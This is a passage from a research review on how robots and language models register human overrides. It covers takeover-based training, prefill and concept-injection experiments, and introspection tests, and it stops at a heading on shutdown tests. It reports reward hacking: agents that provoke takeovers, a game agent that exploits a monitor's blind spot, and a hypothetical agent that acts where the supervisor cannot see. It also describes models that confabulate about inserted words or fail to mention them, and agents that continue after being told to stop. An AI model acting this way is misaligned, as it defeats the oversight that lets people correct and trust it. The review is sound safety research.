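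When the images of the lights were blurred, a network that received a marker for each outside disturbance learned to answer within a few thousand trials. Without the marker, it took closer to fifty thousand. This is encouraging for overrides, because the network without the marker had to detect on its own when a light came on without its usual cause. However, it earned reward only for its answer, whereas a drone earns reward for reaching a destination.

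In the other experiment, a network watched a white block bounce around a small room for 20 steps. One of three buttons opened a door when the block touched it. The network then controlled a different block and had ten steps to reach the open door, too few to try all three buttons. After about 200,000 trials, it usually went straight to the correct button. It wasn't copying the white block's path, and the white block had no goal to imitate.

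| Marker | Evidence from trained networks |
|---|---|
| Expecting less from an effect that came from outside | Dasgupta and colleagues found it when a signal named the variable |
| Learning from events that no agent intended | Lansdell found it with the lights and the bouncing block |
| Acting on such a relation in a way nobody demonstrated | Lansdell found it in the room with the door, after long training on that task |
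| Not copying a demonstrator's needless steps | Imitators that could see their previous action copied it and did worse, as de Haan and colleagues found |
| Combining what one learns from one's own actions, from others and from accidents | These experiments did not test it |

Lansdell's list also includes choosing the right tool for a job. Torresan and Baltieri illustrate how hard such behaviour is to interpret. A few capuchin monkeys learn to push food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap, but only after long trial and error, and they keep making mistakes that suggest they don't understand the task. Some chimpanzees push from the correct side almost immediately, but researchers dispute whether this shows understanding. Torresan and Baltieri conclude that it isn't obvious what the markers of causal intervention are.

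In both sets of experiments, networks learned to distinguish interventions when reward depended on it, so the claim that networks can hardly be aware of interventions is too strong. It may be roughly right for agents trained for something else. The standard drone was overridden many times in training and had an incentive to handle overrides well, but after regaining control it still flew much worse than the networks that received explicit information about the override.

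These markers all concern interventions on the outside world, whereas an override acts on the agent itself. The rat experiment could be adapted to test overrides. At the crossing where dangers tend to last, an experimenter could bring the robot to the same spot with the same sensor readings in two ways, once by its own stop and once by an informed supervisor's. As calculated earlier, the probability of danger when the robot next chooses is 0.2 after its own stop and 0.6 after the supervisor's. A robot that registers the difference should propose "go" in the first case and wait in the second. If the supervisor had been stopping it at random, it should propose "go" in both cases. A robot that still waited after the supervisor's stop would be reacting to the override without taking into account whether it was evidence of danger.

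## Robots and vehicles trained on human takeovers

In a takeover, a human overrides the robot during training, steers it for a while and then hands control back. Engineers mostly want the human's corrections as training data. The learner can use both the human's actions and the fact that the human saw a reason to step in. Working systems use takeovers in four ways: they copy the human's actions, store the takeover like any other experience, rate the human's action above the agent's, or penalise the agent for having needed help.

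### Copying the human

In human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, the agent drives until a human takes over. The program saves each situation in which the human was steering and the action the human took, then trains the policy to reproduce those actions. As *UniIntervene++* (2026) explains, in the original DAgger an expert instead specifies what to do in situations that the agent has reached, which makes the method closely related to counterfactual teaching.

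Suppose a car drifts towards the verge and a human steers it back. The training set records the correction as the car's own action, with entries such as "near the verge, steer left". The set omits the drift, so the car learns how to recover but gets no signal that drifting was a mistake.

Copying also limits the agent to the human's skill. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this learns to brake late, when it would be better to avoid the situation. Taking over a humanoid robot is even harder, because the operator must control its whole body and hands. *ROVE* (2026) warns that robots can pick up hesitant or wrong behaviour from such corrections, and instead learns a value function from the mixed-quality data.

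π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, a method from the company Physical Intelligence for training a vision-language-action model. Such a model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. The robot attempts a task, and in some attempts an operator can take over. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action brings enough progress compared with that prediction, the program adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input when training on that action, and otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to copy both good and bad actions, each with its label, and receives the positive text when the robot is deployed.

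Every human correction gets the positive label, whatever the second network predicts. Demonstrations for the task also get it, as do the robot's own actions when they go well. The label therefore marks how good an action was rather than who took it. Amin and colleagues consider it reasonable to label every correction positive if experts always correct well, but they concede that taking over is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

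The tasks were making espresso with a commercial machine, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. These gains come from the robot's own practice as well as from corrections, so they don't show how much the takeovers contributed. The model had also started from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

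### Storing the takeover as ordinary experience

A learner that receives a reward for the task doesn't have to assume that the human acted well. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, HIL-SERL. An operator watches a robot arm and can take over with a 3D mouse. A classifier gives a reward when the camera images show a finished task. For each step of a takeover, the system stores the human's action and the reward that followed. It estimates the value of that action with the same equation it uses for the robot's own actions.

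Human steps differ from the robot's own steps only in where the system stores them. One data store starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other collects experience during training. Takeover steps go into both stores, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each update draws half of its data from each store, so human steps carry extra weight, but the equations contain no variable for who acted.

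On seven assembly subtasks, such as inserting a memory card or plugging in a USB cable, the HIL-SERL robots reached 100% success after one to two and a half hours of training. Policies trained to imitate the same amount of human data succeeded 26% to 95% of the time. The HIL-SERL robots were also 1.7 to 3.7 times as fast, so they had learned more than the human's movements.

HIL-SERL estimates the value of the next step using an action drawn from the robot's policy, as virtual Sarsa does. In theory, overrides then stop affecting the learned values once the robot has tried every action often enough. Early in training it hasn't, and Luo, Xu and colleagues warn that repeated long takeovers ending in success make the value estimates too high. Presumably the learner has seen only the human finish the task, so it overestimates the robot's chances when the robot is close to failing. The researchers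 recommend that operators make short, specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. A separate bias arises if the operator sees something the cameras miss, because that information confounds learning, as it does with any supervisor who knows more than the learner.

### Rating the human's action above the agent's

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, train driving agents without any task reward. Their method, HACO, stores both the human's action a_h and the agent's proposed action a_n during a takeover. Training then reduces the difference

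Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h),

which raises the value of what the human did and lowers the value of what the agent had proposed. Ordinary Q updates, with the reward term removed, spread these values to earlier steps.

The HACO agent had to drive a simulated car through traffic and obstacles to a destination. A human at a steering wheel supplied 8,316 of the 30,000 training steps, in about 50 minutes. Driving alone in new scenes, the agent reached the destination 83% of the time, compared with 98% for a human. The best conventional reinforcement learner reached it 82% of the time, but it needed a million training steps and had about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with 30 for HACO.

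*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler version of the method, PVP, which trains Q(s, a_h) towards +1 and Q(s, a_n) towards −1. PVP reached 86% on the same driving benchmark with 14,600 human steps out of 40,000. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, it learned a driving task in 16 minutes with 1,200 human steps.

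| Method | Success in the 2022 paper | Success in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 4% | 5% |
| Copying with extra weight on takeovers | 64% | 47% |
| HACO | 83% | 14% |
| PVP | – | 86% |

HACO's fall from 83% to 14% is a reason for caution about the whole table, especially since the two teams share members. The second set of experiments used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, and most of the comparison methods that involved a human ran only once. The ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that well under an hour of human driving can replace a great deal of trial and error.

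Unlike HG-DAgger, these systems record both the human's action and the agent's, so the training program can distinguish them. The value network doesn't receive that information. Suppose that at one spot on the road, the human braked in three takeovers and overrode the agent's proposal to brake in a fourth. The labels for braking are +1 three times and −1 once, and on their own they pull its value towards 0.5. This value rates braking at that spot, and the car can use it without representing another driver.

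Rating human actions highly can teach an agent to provoke takeovers. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for every step the human drove, and the agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the human would always be in control. When Li and colleagues removed HACO's separate penalty for takeovers, the agent drove straight at the edge of the road, where the human would intervene. In tests without a human, it never reached its destination.

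PVP's equation creates a weak form of the same incentive. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads directly to a situation where the human has demonstrated an action has a value of about 0.99, and one that leads there in ten steps has a value of about 0.90. PVP still works without a separate penalty, possibly because its labels keep the values within fixed limits, whereas HACO's values can keep growing.

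*BEE* (2026), a newer system, trains a network to predict how a human would correct a proposed action and how consistent the correction would be along each dimension of the movement. The policy stays close to the human's corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. BEE averaged 91.2% success on three real tasks and one simulated one, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods given the same amount of online data, and it needed the fewest takeovers on every real task. Its correction model represents how the executed action would depend on the proposed one, which is part of what an agent would need to anticipate a supervisor.

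### Penalising the need for help

The penalty is the oldest of these ideas in deep reinforcement learning for safety. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human spend about four and a half hours watching an agent learn an Atari game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the human substituted a safe one and replaced the reward with a penalty. A second network, the Blocker, learned to imitate the human's decisions and then took over supervising the agent.

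The catastrophes to be prevented were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The blocked agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Agents that received the penalty without being blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. The blocked Pong agent still proposed forbidden moves about once in a hundred episodes. The rate dropped to zero only when Saunders and colleagues stopped its learning and made it always choose its most probable action, which suggests that it kept forgetting what the penalty had taught it.

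RLIF learns only from a penalty of −1 on the step before a takeover, with every other step receiving 0. The human's actions also enter the data. The method assumes that the human is more likely to step in when the agent acts badly, but not that the human's own actions are good. Luo, Dong and colleagues tested this in simulation by comparing experts who usually stepped in when the agent's action was clearly worse than their own with experts who stepped in at random. The table gives the results for the weakest experts, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score.

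| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The timing of the takeovers clearly mattered, and the agents far outperformed the experts who had corrected them. But random takeovers carry no information about mistakes, so the hopper's 75 must come from something else, perhaps the small dataset that RLIF starts with. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after six rounds, or 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

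A penalty for takeovers favours anything that makes them rarer, not just better driving. Suppose the crossing robot, which can't sense danger, receives −1 for each takeover and no other reward, and that a perfect supervisor takes over at every dangerous crossing. "Go" then has an average reward of −0.2 and "stop" has a reward of 0, so the robot learns to wait forever. If the supervisor also takes over with probability r when the robot waits at a safe road, the average reward for waiting falls to −0.8r, and the robot learns to go once r exceeds 1/4. But at another crossing, behind a hedge where the supervisor can't see the robot, going brings no penalty however dangerous it is, so the robot can earn the same perfect score there as one that drives well.

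RLIF comes with a guarantee, but its assumptions leave no room for the hedge. Takeovers must be likely wherever the agent's action is worse than the expert's by more than a margin δ, and unlikely elsewhere. The learned policy then falls short of the best possible one by at most

min(shortfall of the expert, shortfall of the policy the expert judges by) + δε/(1 − γ),

where ε measures how often the learned policy differs from those two. A person who is a poor driver but a good judge of driving can therefore train a good driver. An agent that can choose where the supervisor looks is outside the theorem.

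There is evidence that training on takeovers has the intended effect. On the pen task, takeovers became rarer as success rose. HACO's takeover rate also fell during training, and the resulting agent could drive by itself.

There is less evidence for the unintended effects. HACO penalizes the first step of a takeover according to the angle between the agent's action and the human's. The penalty is 0 if they point the same way, 1 at a right angle and 2 if they are opposite. When Li and colleagues replaced this with a constant penalty of 1, the agent never left its starting point. They attribute this to slow human reactions, since the agent may already be braking correctly by the time the human takes over, and a constant penalty punishes it for braking. That is plausible, but a parked car may also give a supervisor fewer reasons to step in, and a single run can't distinguish between the two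 explanations. The full HACO agent was also too cautious and often yielded at intersections. Li and colleagues attribute this to human rescuers, who typically slow the car down, so the agent probably learned from the corrections and wasn't simply avoiding them.

The clearest case of an agent finding a gap in supervision comes from Road Runner. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and collect more points than the second level would bring. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent began waiting in the top right corner, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and deaths rose almost to the level without supervision. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth. But because dying in the corner earned points, an agent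 unaffected by the penalty would also have had a reason to go there.

Two experimental designs narrow down what the agent has learned. The first tests it without a supervisor, on a measure other than takeovers, which exposes both the car that avoids takeovers by staying parked and the car that relies on being rescued. Li and colleagues and Peng and colleagues run such tests in new scenes, and *ReF-HIL* (2026), which trains a robot arm from 20 demonstrations and later corrections, also evaluates final policies without human help. The second randomises the takeovers, as in RLIF, to show whether the agent learned anything from their timing. An agent can pass both tests and still prefer to drive behind the hedge, out of the supervisor's sight, when it gets the chance.

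An experimenter could test for that preference by giving the supervisor a known blind spot where the task is no easier and the reward is no higher. If the agent went there more often than a copy trained without the penalty, evasion would be the natural explanation. The gridworld with the off switch comes close to this test, since the detour to the button had no other purpose. The question will matter more as networks replace human supervisors. In *UniIntervene++*, a learned agent decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control, though a human can still step in. Such a supervisor, like the Blocker, may have blind spots that nobody knows about.

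### Success without a record of who acted

A high success rate doesn't show that the agent represents takeovers. HIL-SERL's policy chooses each action from the current camera images and readings such as the arm's position and forces. Once the operator lets go, the takeover affects these inputs only through where it left the arm and the objects. The policy can't encode who moved them, but it learned from takeovers well enough to succeed every time.

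The Pong agent is harder to judge because its recurrent memory could in principle have kept a record of a blocked move. Its scores don't show whether it did, since a mechanical stop that deducted points would have produced the same images and rewards. Saunders and colleagues replaced the human with a program partway through training, and the agent went on to master the game.

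## Whether language models notice words they did not choose

Unlike the Pong agent, a language model can answer questions about whether it chose its previous words, and researchers can check its answers against the changes they made to its text.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the model reads the longer text before the next step. In the terms used for robots, the text so far is the observation, the distribution is the policy, and the drawn token is the proposed action.

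Whoever runs the software can replace that token. With a prefill, someone else writes the opening of the model's answer and the model continues it. The conversation's formatting marks the prefilled words as the model's own. The log therefore records this override only as an executed action, with no flag showing its source.

A language model can retain information about its own prediction after someone inserts a different word into its output. For every token it reads, the network stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to process later tokens. The numbers stored just before the inserted word partly reflect what the model was about to write, so the network could compare that prediction with the inserted word.

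A language model computes the same numbers from the same tokens, whoever supplied them. If a supervisor inserts exactly the word the model would have sampled, the model ends up in the same state as if nobody had interfered. It can detect an inserted word only if the word fits badly with what it would have written, or if the insertion leaves some other trace in the text.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

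One sign of recognition is how confidently a model continues. The entropy of its next-token distribution is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when it is torn between two equally likely ones.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) report in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model's output entropy is three to four times lower on its own text than on other text. The difference is much larger in some of their comparisons. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages, but web pages also differ from chat replies in subject and format.

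In their fairer cross-model comparison, five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and each model then read all five sets of answers as if they were its own replies. Every model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written itself. Llama had lower entropy on its own answers than on Qwen's, and Qwen had lower entropy on its own than on Llama's, so the result can't be due to one model writing more predictable prose. The result also held when all five models were told to talk like pirates.

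The effect grew with each larger size class of model. It was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The result at 2 billion contradicts the paper's summary that the effect holds across size classes.

Whether a model notices words it did not choose also depends on its training. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers. Preference training, here using a method called DPO, then makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can verify.

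| Checkpoint | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without chat formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | No clear difference from other models' text | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |
| After preference training | Lower entropy | Lower entropy |
| After reinforcement learning | Gap widens | Gap widens most |

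The effect does not require reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own output. The first two methods also produced it, using text that the model did not generate during that training. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a cascade in which training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its own replies contain fewer surprising tokens, and a run of unsurprising tokens makes it more confident still. They don't claim to have a full account.

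### What surprise does inside the network

The surprise of a token is S = −log P(token), where P is the probability the model gave it beforehand. Tokens sampled from the model's own distribution have an average surprise equal to the entropy of that distribution. Text written by someone else usually has a higher average surprise.

To measure the effect, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the preceding text fixed, added a single token that was more or less likely, and recorded the new entropy H′. The results roughly followed a straight line:

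(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β.

Suppose H is 1 nat and the added token had a probability of 5%, which makes its surprise about 3 nats. The fraction on the right is then about 2. If we make up a slope a of 0.1 and set β to zero, entropy would rise by about 20%.

The slope was similar in the pretrained model and in the chat model, with or without chat formatting. But β was near zero outside a chat and strongly negative inside one. So in a chat, the model becomes more confident even after a token exactly as surprising as it should expect. An unusually surprising token counteracts this increase in confidence.

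The network encodes surprise, and this encoding affects its output. Asvin G. and Lindsey averaged the network's activations over tokens with similar surprise, then pushed the activations towards one of these averages. Pushing towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. The network also encodes its own entropy, but pushing along that encoding across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy in a chat by only 0.04. A probe would have found both quantities but not this difference in their effects.

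They also kept the model and the chat format fixed and replaced the assistant's replies with those of a much smaller model. The directions encoding surprise and entropy were then nearly at right angles to the ones the network used for its own replies. That looks like an internal distinction between its own text and text it did not write, though the smaller model's replies presumably also differ in quality and style.

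A further test controls for style by using words the model wrote itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked the model to describe haggis, then took its opening words, "Haggis is", and used them as a prefill after a request to think of a food. Chat models usually settle on one topic for open requests like this before they write anything, so the prefill probably replaced a different planned topic. Entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than after the request to describe haggis, and the same happened with all eight topics they tried. In the pretrained model, which spreads its choices widely, the prefill had the opposite effect. This suggests that the chat model responds differently to identical words depending on whether they match the answer it was going to write. However, because the requests also differ, some of the gap could come from the open request itself.

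### Asking a model whether someone wrote its words

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether it wrote all of its answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. They had it answer the question, review its answer and judge whether the beginning was prefilled. In the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99.

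They then changed the stored keys and values for the user's question, leaving the visible text alone. This technique, called patching, could push the verdict either way:

- To create a false report, they let the model choose a food freely, then replaced the stored numbers for "think of a food" with those for "describe haggis". The model now reported a prefill that had never happened. This worked for all eight topics at some starting point of the patch, and for five of them when the patch began with the first generated token.
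- To suppress a true report, they prefilled "Haggis is" after the open request and made the same replacement. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell below 0.01 for four of the five topics and to 0.16 for the other.

The patch worked even when it began after the answer was complete, just before the model examined it. So the verdict seems to come from a comparison the network makes when it answers the question, rather than from a record made when the prefill arrived.

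This comparison does not use the surprise signal. Asvin G. and Lindsey split the effect of the patch into a part along the directions that encode surprise and entropy, and the remainder. Adding only the surprise and entropy part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. The network therefore has at least two mechanisms that respond to foreign text, one that changes how confidently it continues and another that produces the verdict. A model could become less confident after an override and still answer that nothing had happened.

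They suggest that the verdict depends on a stored intention, but this is less clear because the keys and values they replaced also contain the question. Even without a stored intention, a model could compare the patched question, a request for haggis, with an answer about, say, pizza, and reasonably classify the answer as tampered with.

### Making a model accept a word as its own

An experiment on Anthropic's Claude models comes closer to isolating the intention. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed a model an ordinary sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey filled in the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Models typically called it an accident.

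Lindsey then used concept injection, which adds a pattern for a concept to the network's activations. The pattern for bread is the model's activations when someone asks it about bread, minus the average over 100 other words. Lindsey added this pattern while the model was processing the sentence, before it reached the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often. In some cases it replied that it had meant "bread" and made up a reason why the sentence had reminded it of bread.

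Each condition used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and several controls narrow down the explanation:

- Lindsey also injected the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that interference alone was not enough. The effect counted only to the extent that it exceeded both this control and trials without any injection.
- Injecting the matching pattern after the inserted word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect.
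- In separate trials, Lindsey asked the model to copy out the sentence, to check that the injection had not overwritten what it read.

The timing is the most informative result. If the model judged the word only by rereading the conversation, a pattern injected just before the verdict should have changed the verdict at least as effectively as one injected earlier. It did not, so the model appears to use its state from before the word appeared. This is also better evidence than the patching experiment, because the injected pattern represents an answer rather than a different question.

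Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and variants trained to avoid refusals. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect. Many others showed some effect, but their scores may be overstated because each is the largest reduction found across five injection strengths and many layers. With 50 trials per setting, the best of many settings will look somewhat effective by chance. All the models predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

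Injection can make a model accept a word it would otherwise disown, so a supervisor could also use it to hide an override. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes injecting a topic so that a model acts as if the user had asked for a haiku about it. A warning that named the real topic did not correct the model, and telling models that someone had modified them did not help either. When the researchers typed the wrong topic into the request instead of injecting it, the warning that named the real topic corrected one model in six of eight cases.

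### Recognising a prefill and resisting it

Single random words are easy for a model to disown. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used longer and more plausible insertions. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions with two options, such as tea or coffee, and kept those where the model gave the same answer to seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the option the model had not chosen, either into its reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an invented earlier reply.

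Researchers measured whether the model identified inserted text as foreign when asked, and whether it returned to its usual preference. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. With the most helpful prompts, it identified 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

Models often identified the inserted text as foreign or resisted it, but not both. When the insertion was the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 called it foreign but went along with it in 28% of cases, and resisted it while claiming it as its own in 12%. When the insertion was an invented earlier reply, the figures were 4% and 28%. Across eight models, the correlation between identifying the text and resisting it was only 0.08. This fits with the separate mechanisms in Llama, although behavioural experiments like these can't show what happens inside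 a network.

Models also rarely volunteer what they can detect. In a larger test with 14 models, several could tell an original reply from a replacement well above chance when asked. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones to remark on the replacement, and they did so rarely. A model's failure to mention a replacement is therefore weak evidence that it did not notice.

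### Replacing every "the"

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), a program changes the model's answer while the model is writing it, whereas a prefill happens once, before the model has written anything. Whenever the model writes "the", the program replaces it with another word, such as "scarf", and the model continues from there. This resembles a supervisor who changes every "go" an agent chooses to "stop".

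The benchmark combines each of 100 factual questions with 101 replacements, for 10,100 trials per model. Cetoli ran it on 19 open-weight models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters. One measure is the rise in surprise (also called surprisal) and entropy over the eight tokens after each replacement, compared with an undisturbed answer to the same question. The other is a vote by three language models on whether each answer remarks on the odd word, is still correct, becomes incoherent or fixated on the word, or states that a word was switched.

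Surprisal and entropy rose in all 19 models, but what the models wrote varied widely. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Remarks on the odd word | Answers correctly | Derails | Rise in surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 48% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 32% | 82% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 12% | 97% | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 28% | 82% | 0.40 |
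| Phi-4 | 1% | 48% | 62% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1% | 36% | 79% | 0.06 |

The models with the largest internal disturbance did not comment the most. Model family seemed to matter more than size or a built-in reasoning mode, neither of which reliably predicted which models would comment.

Fewer than 0.1% of answers overall, and at most 1.3% for any model, mentioned a switch, which was the real cause. When models did comment, they usually blamed a typo or a mistake in the user's question, or took responsibility themselves. One Gemma model said it had been trying to be playful. So these models mostly treated the override as their own action, even when they noticed something wrong with it.

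The near-zero rate probably understates what the models could report. The program keeps replacing "the" while a model tries to explain the problem, so an attempt to name the mistake comes out garbled too. Cetoli also notes that the test left out the largest models, used compressed versions of several others, and used each model's default settings.

The rise in surprisal is also hard to interpret, because a sentence with "scarf" in place of "the" is difficult to continue whoever wrote it. The benchmark has no condition in which the same garbled sentence appears in the user's message, so it can't show that the models respond specifically to interference with their own output.

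### Improbable text or an outside cause

More generally, these models may detect only that a word is improbable, without representing that someone else put it there. Lindsey suggests that the mechanism is a circuit that checks how likely the output was, given the network's earlier activations.

Improbability is good evidence of an override. Suppose a supervisor replaces the model's word half of the time. If the supervisor would choose a given word with probability r and the model with probability p, the chance that the supervisor supplied it is

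r / (r + p).

For a random word from a list of 50, r is 0.02. If the model would have said "bread" one time in a million, the chance of an insertion is above 99.99%. If the model would have said it half of the time, the chance is about 4%. When the model and the inserter are equally likely to choose a word, its appearance is no evidence of who chose it. A model that could not use improbability would have almost no evidence of an insertion, so relying on improbability does not show that the model lacks the idea of an outside cause. The important question is whether the network goes on to infer such a cause.

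*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found little sign of this in a related test. Lindsey had also told models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they noticed any. Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

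Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be sensitive to anything unusual. They also point out that a model could follow a simple rule and output "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. The output would often be correct, even though the model didn't represent what had happened to it.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models seemed to detect that something had happened without identifying what it was. At the best layers, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of coherent answers and Llama in 32%, but they named the right concept at most 14% and 13% of the time, respectively. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

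Some of these reports came from a tendency to say yes. With an injection at one of the better settings, 29% of Qwen's answers also reported a feeling of having hands. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think there is a real signal. The answers may even understate it, because when a model denied an injection, its middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than usual, and later layers suppressed this. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar weakening in the final layers of three models, in a version of the test where the injection ends before the question about it.

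One of Lederman and Mahowald's controls counts against the simplest version of the rival reading. Without injecting anything, they replaced the model's opening "Ok" with an out-of-place word such as "Bread". Neither model ever reported an injected thought, so a visibly odd word in a model's own turn was not enough to prompt such a report, at least when the question was about thoughts and not about the word.

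Evidence from prefills is mixed. The haggis experiment and Lindsey's injections suggest that models compare a word with their own earlier plans, a more specific check than noticing strange text. But Wang and colleagues found that models also rely on much shallower cues. When a different model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models said far more often that it was not theirs, but were hardly more likely to resist it. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had accidentally left in another model's messages. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim a coding attempt as its own if the attempt had succeeded, while Opus 4.6 denied that most of its own successful attempts were its own.

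These results support the view that some models detect when a word differs from what they would have written, but they don't establish that any of the models attributes the difference to another agent. Asking more models whether they wrote a word is unlikely to settle this, because "that wasn't me" may just be the usual way to describe a word that doesn't fit.

### A test with a hidden fact

A better test would use a task in which the correct conclusions depend on who chose a word. If a model represents an inserted word as someone else's choice, it should draw conclusions from that word that it would not draw from a word it chose itself. A model must make this distinction to avoid self-delusion.

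An experimenter can adapt the game with the prize and the frog to test this. Suppose a model reliably prefers tea to coffee. The experimenter labels two boxes "tea" and "coffee", hides a prize in one of them at random, and asks the model to name the label it prefers. The model's preference is unrelated to where the prize is. A coin toss decides whether the model or a supervisor writes the word. An informed supervisor names the box with the prize, and an uninformed one picks a box at random. The prompt explains these rules but doesn't reveal the model's preference or who wrote the word this time. The experimenter then asks the model how likely the named box is to contain the prize.

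| Supervisor | Word in the model's answer | Correct probability of a prize in the named box |
|---|---|---|
| None | tea | 1/2 |
| None | coffee (a rare draw by the software) | 1/2 |
| Uninformed | coffee | 1/2 |
| Informed | coffee | 1 (almost) |
| Informed | tea | 2/3 |

The last value is 2/3 because "tea" appears in every round the model controls and in half of the rounds the supervisor controls. In 100 rounds it would appear about 75 times, 50 of them with the prize in the tea box.

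The word "coffee" is about equally improbable for the model in all three rows where it appears, so a model that detects only improbable text should give the same answer in each. If the model represents an informed supervisor, its answer should rise to nearly 1 in one of those rows and stay at 1/2 in the others. A self-deluding model's answer would rise above 1/2 even when nobody could have interfered. The experimenter never asks whether someone inserted the word, so a tendency to say yes to that question can't affect the result.

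A model could pass by rereading the conversation and working out which drink it would have named. It would still be attributing the word to someone else, but without needing to remember an intention. Concept injection could distinguish this rereading from memory of an intention. With an informed supervisor, the experimenter would inject the pattern for coffee before the word "coffee" appears. If the model relies on its earlier state and now treats coffee as its usual choice, its estimate should fall from nearly 1 to about 2/3. If it reports that it meant "coffee" but still bets on the coffee box as though the supervisor had named it, its report about the word's source doesn't match what it infers from the word.

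## How language-model agents respond to instructions to stop

A supervisor who tells a model to stop changes only what the model reads, so the model has to carry out the instruction itself, whereas inserting a word changes its output directly. This matters most for agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it run commands, open files and use websites. Researchers have tested what such agents do when they read that they are about to be shut down, that a reviewer has refused an action, or that some systems are off limits.

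An agent that continues after being told to stop may not have recognized that the message changed who decides what it does. It may have recognized the order but given more weight to its task. Or it may have misjudged who has authority, for instance by mistaking a real order for part of a puzzle.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

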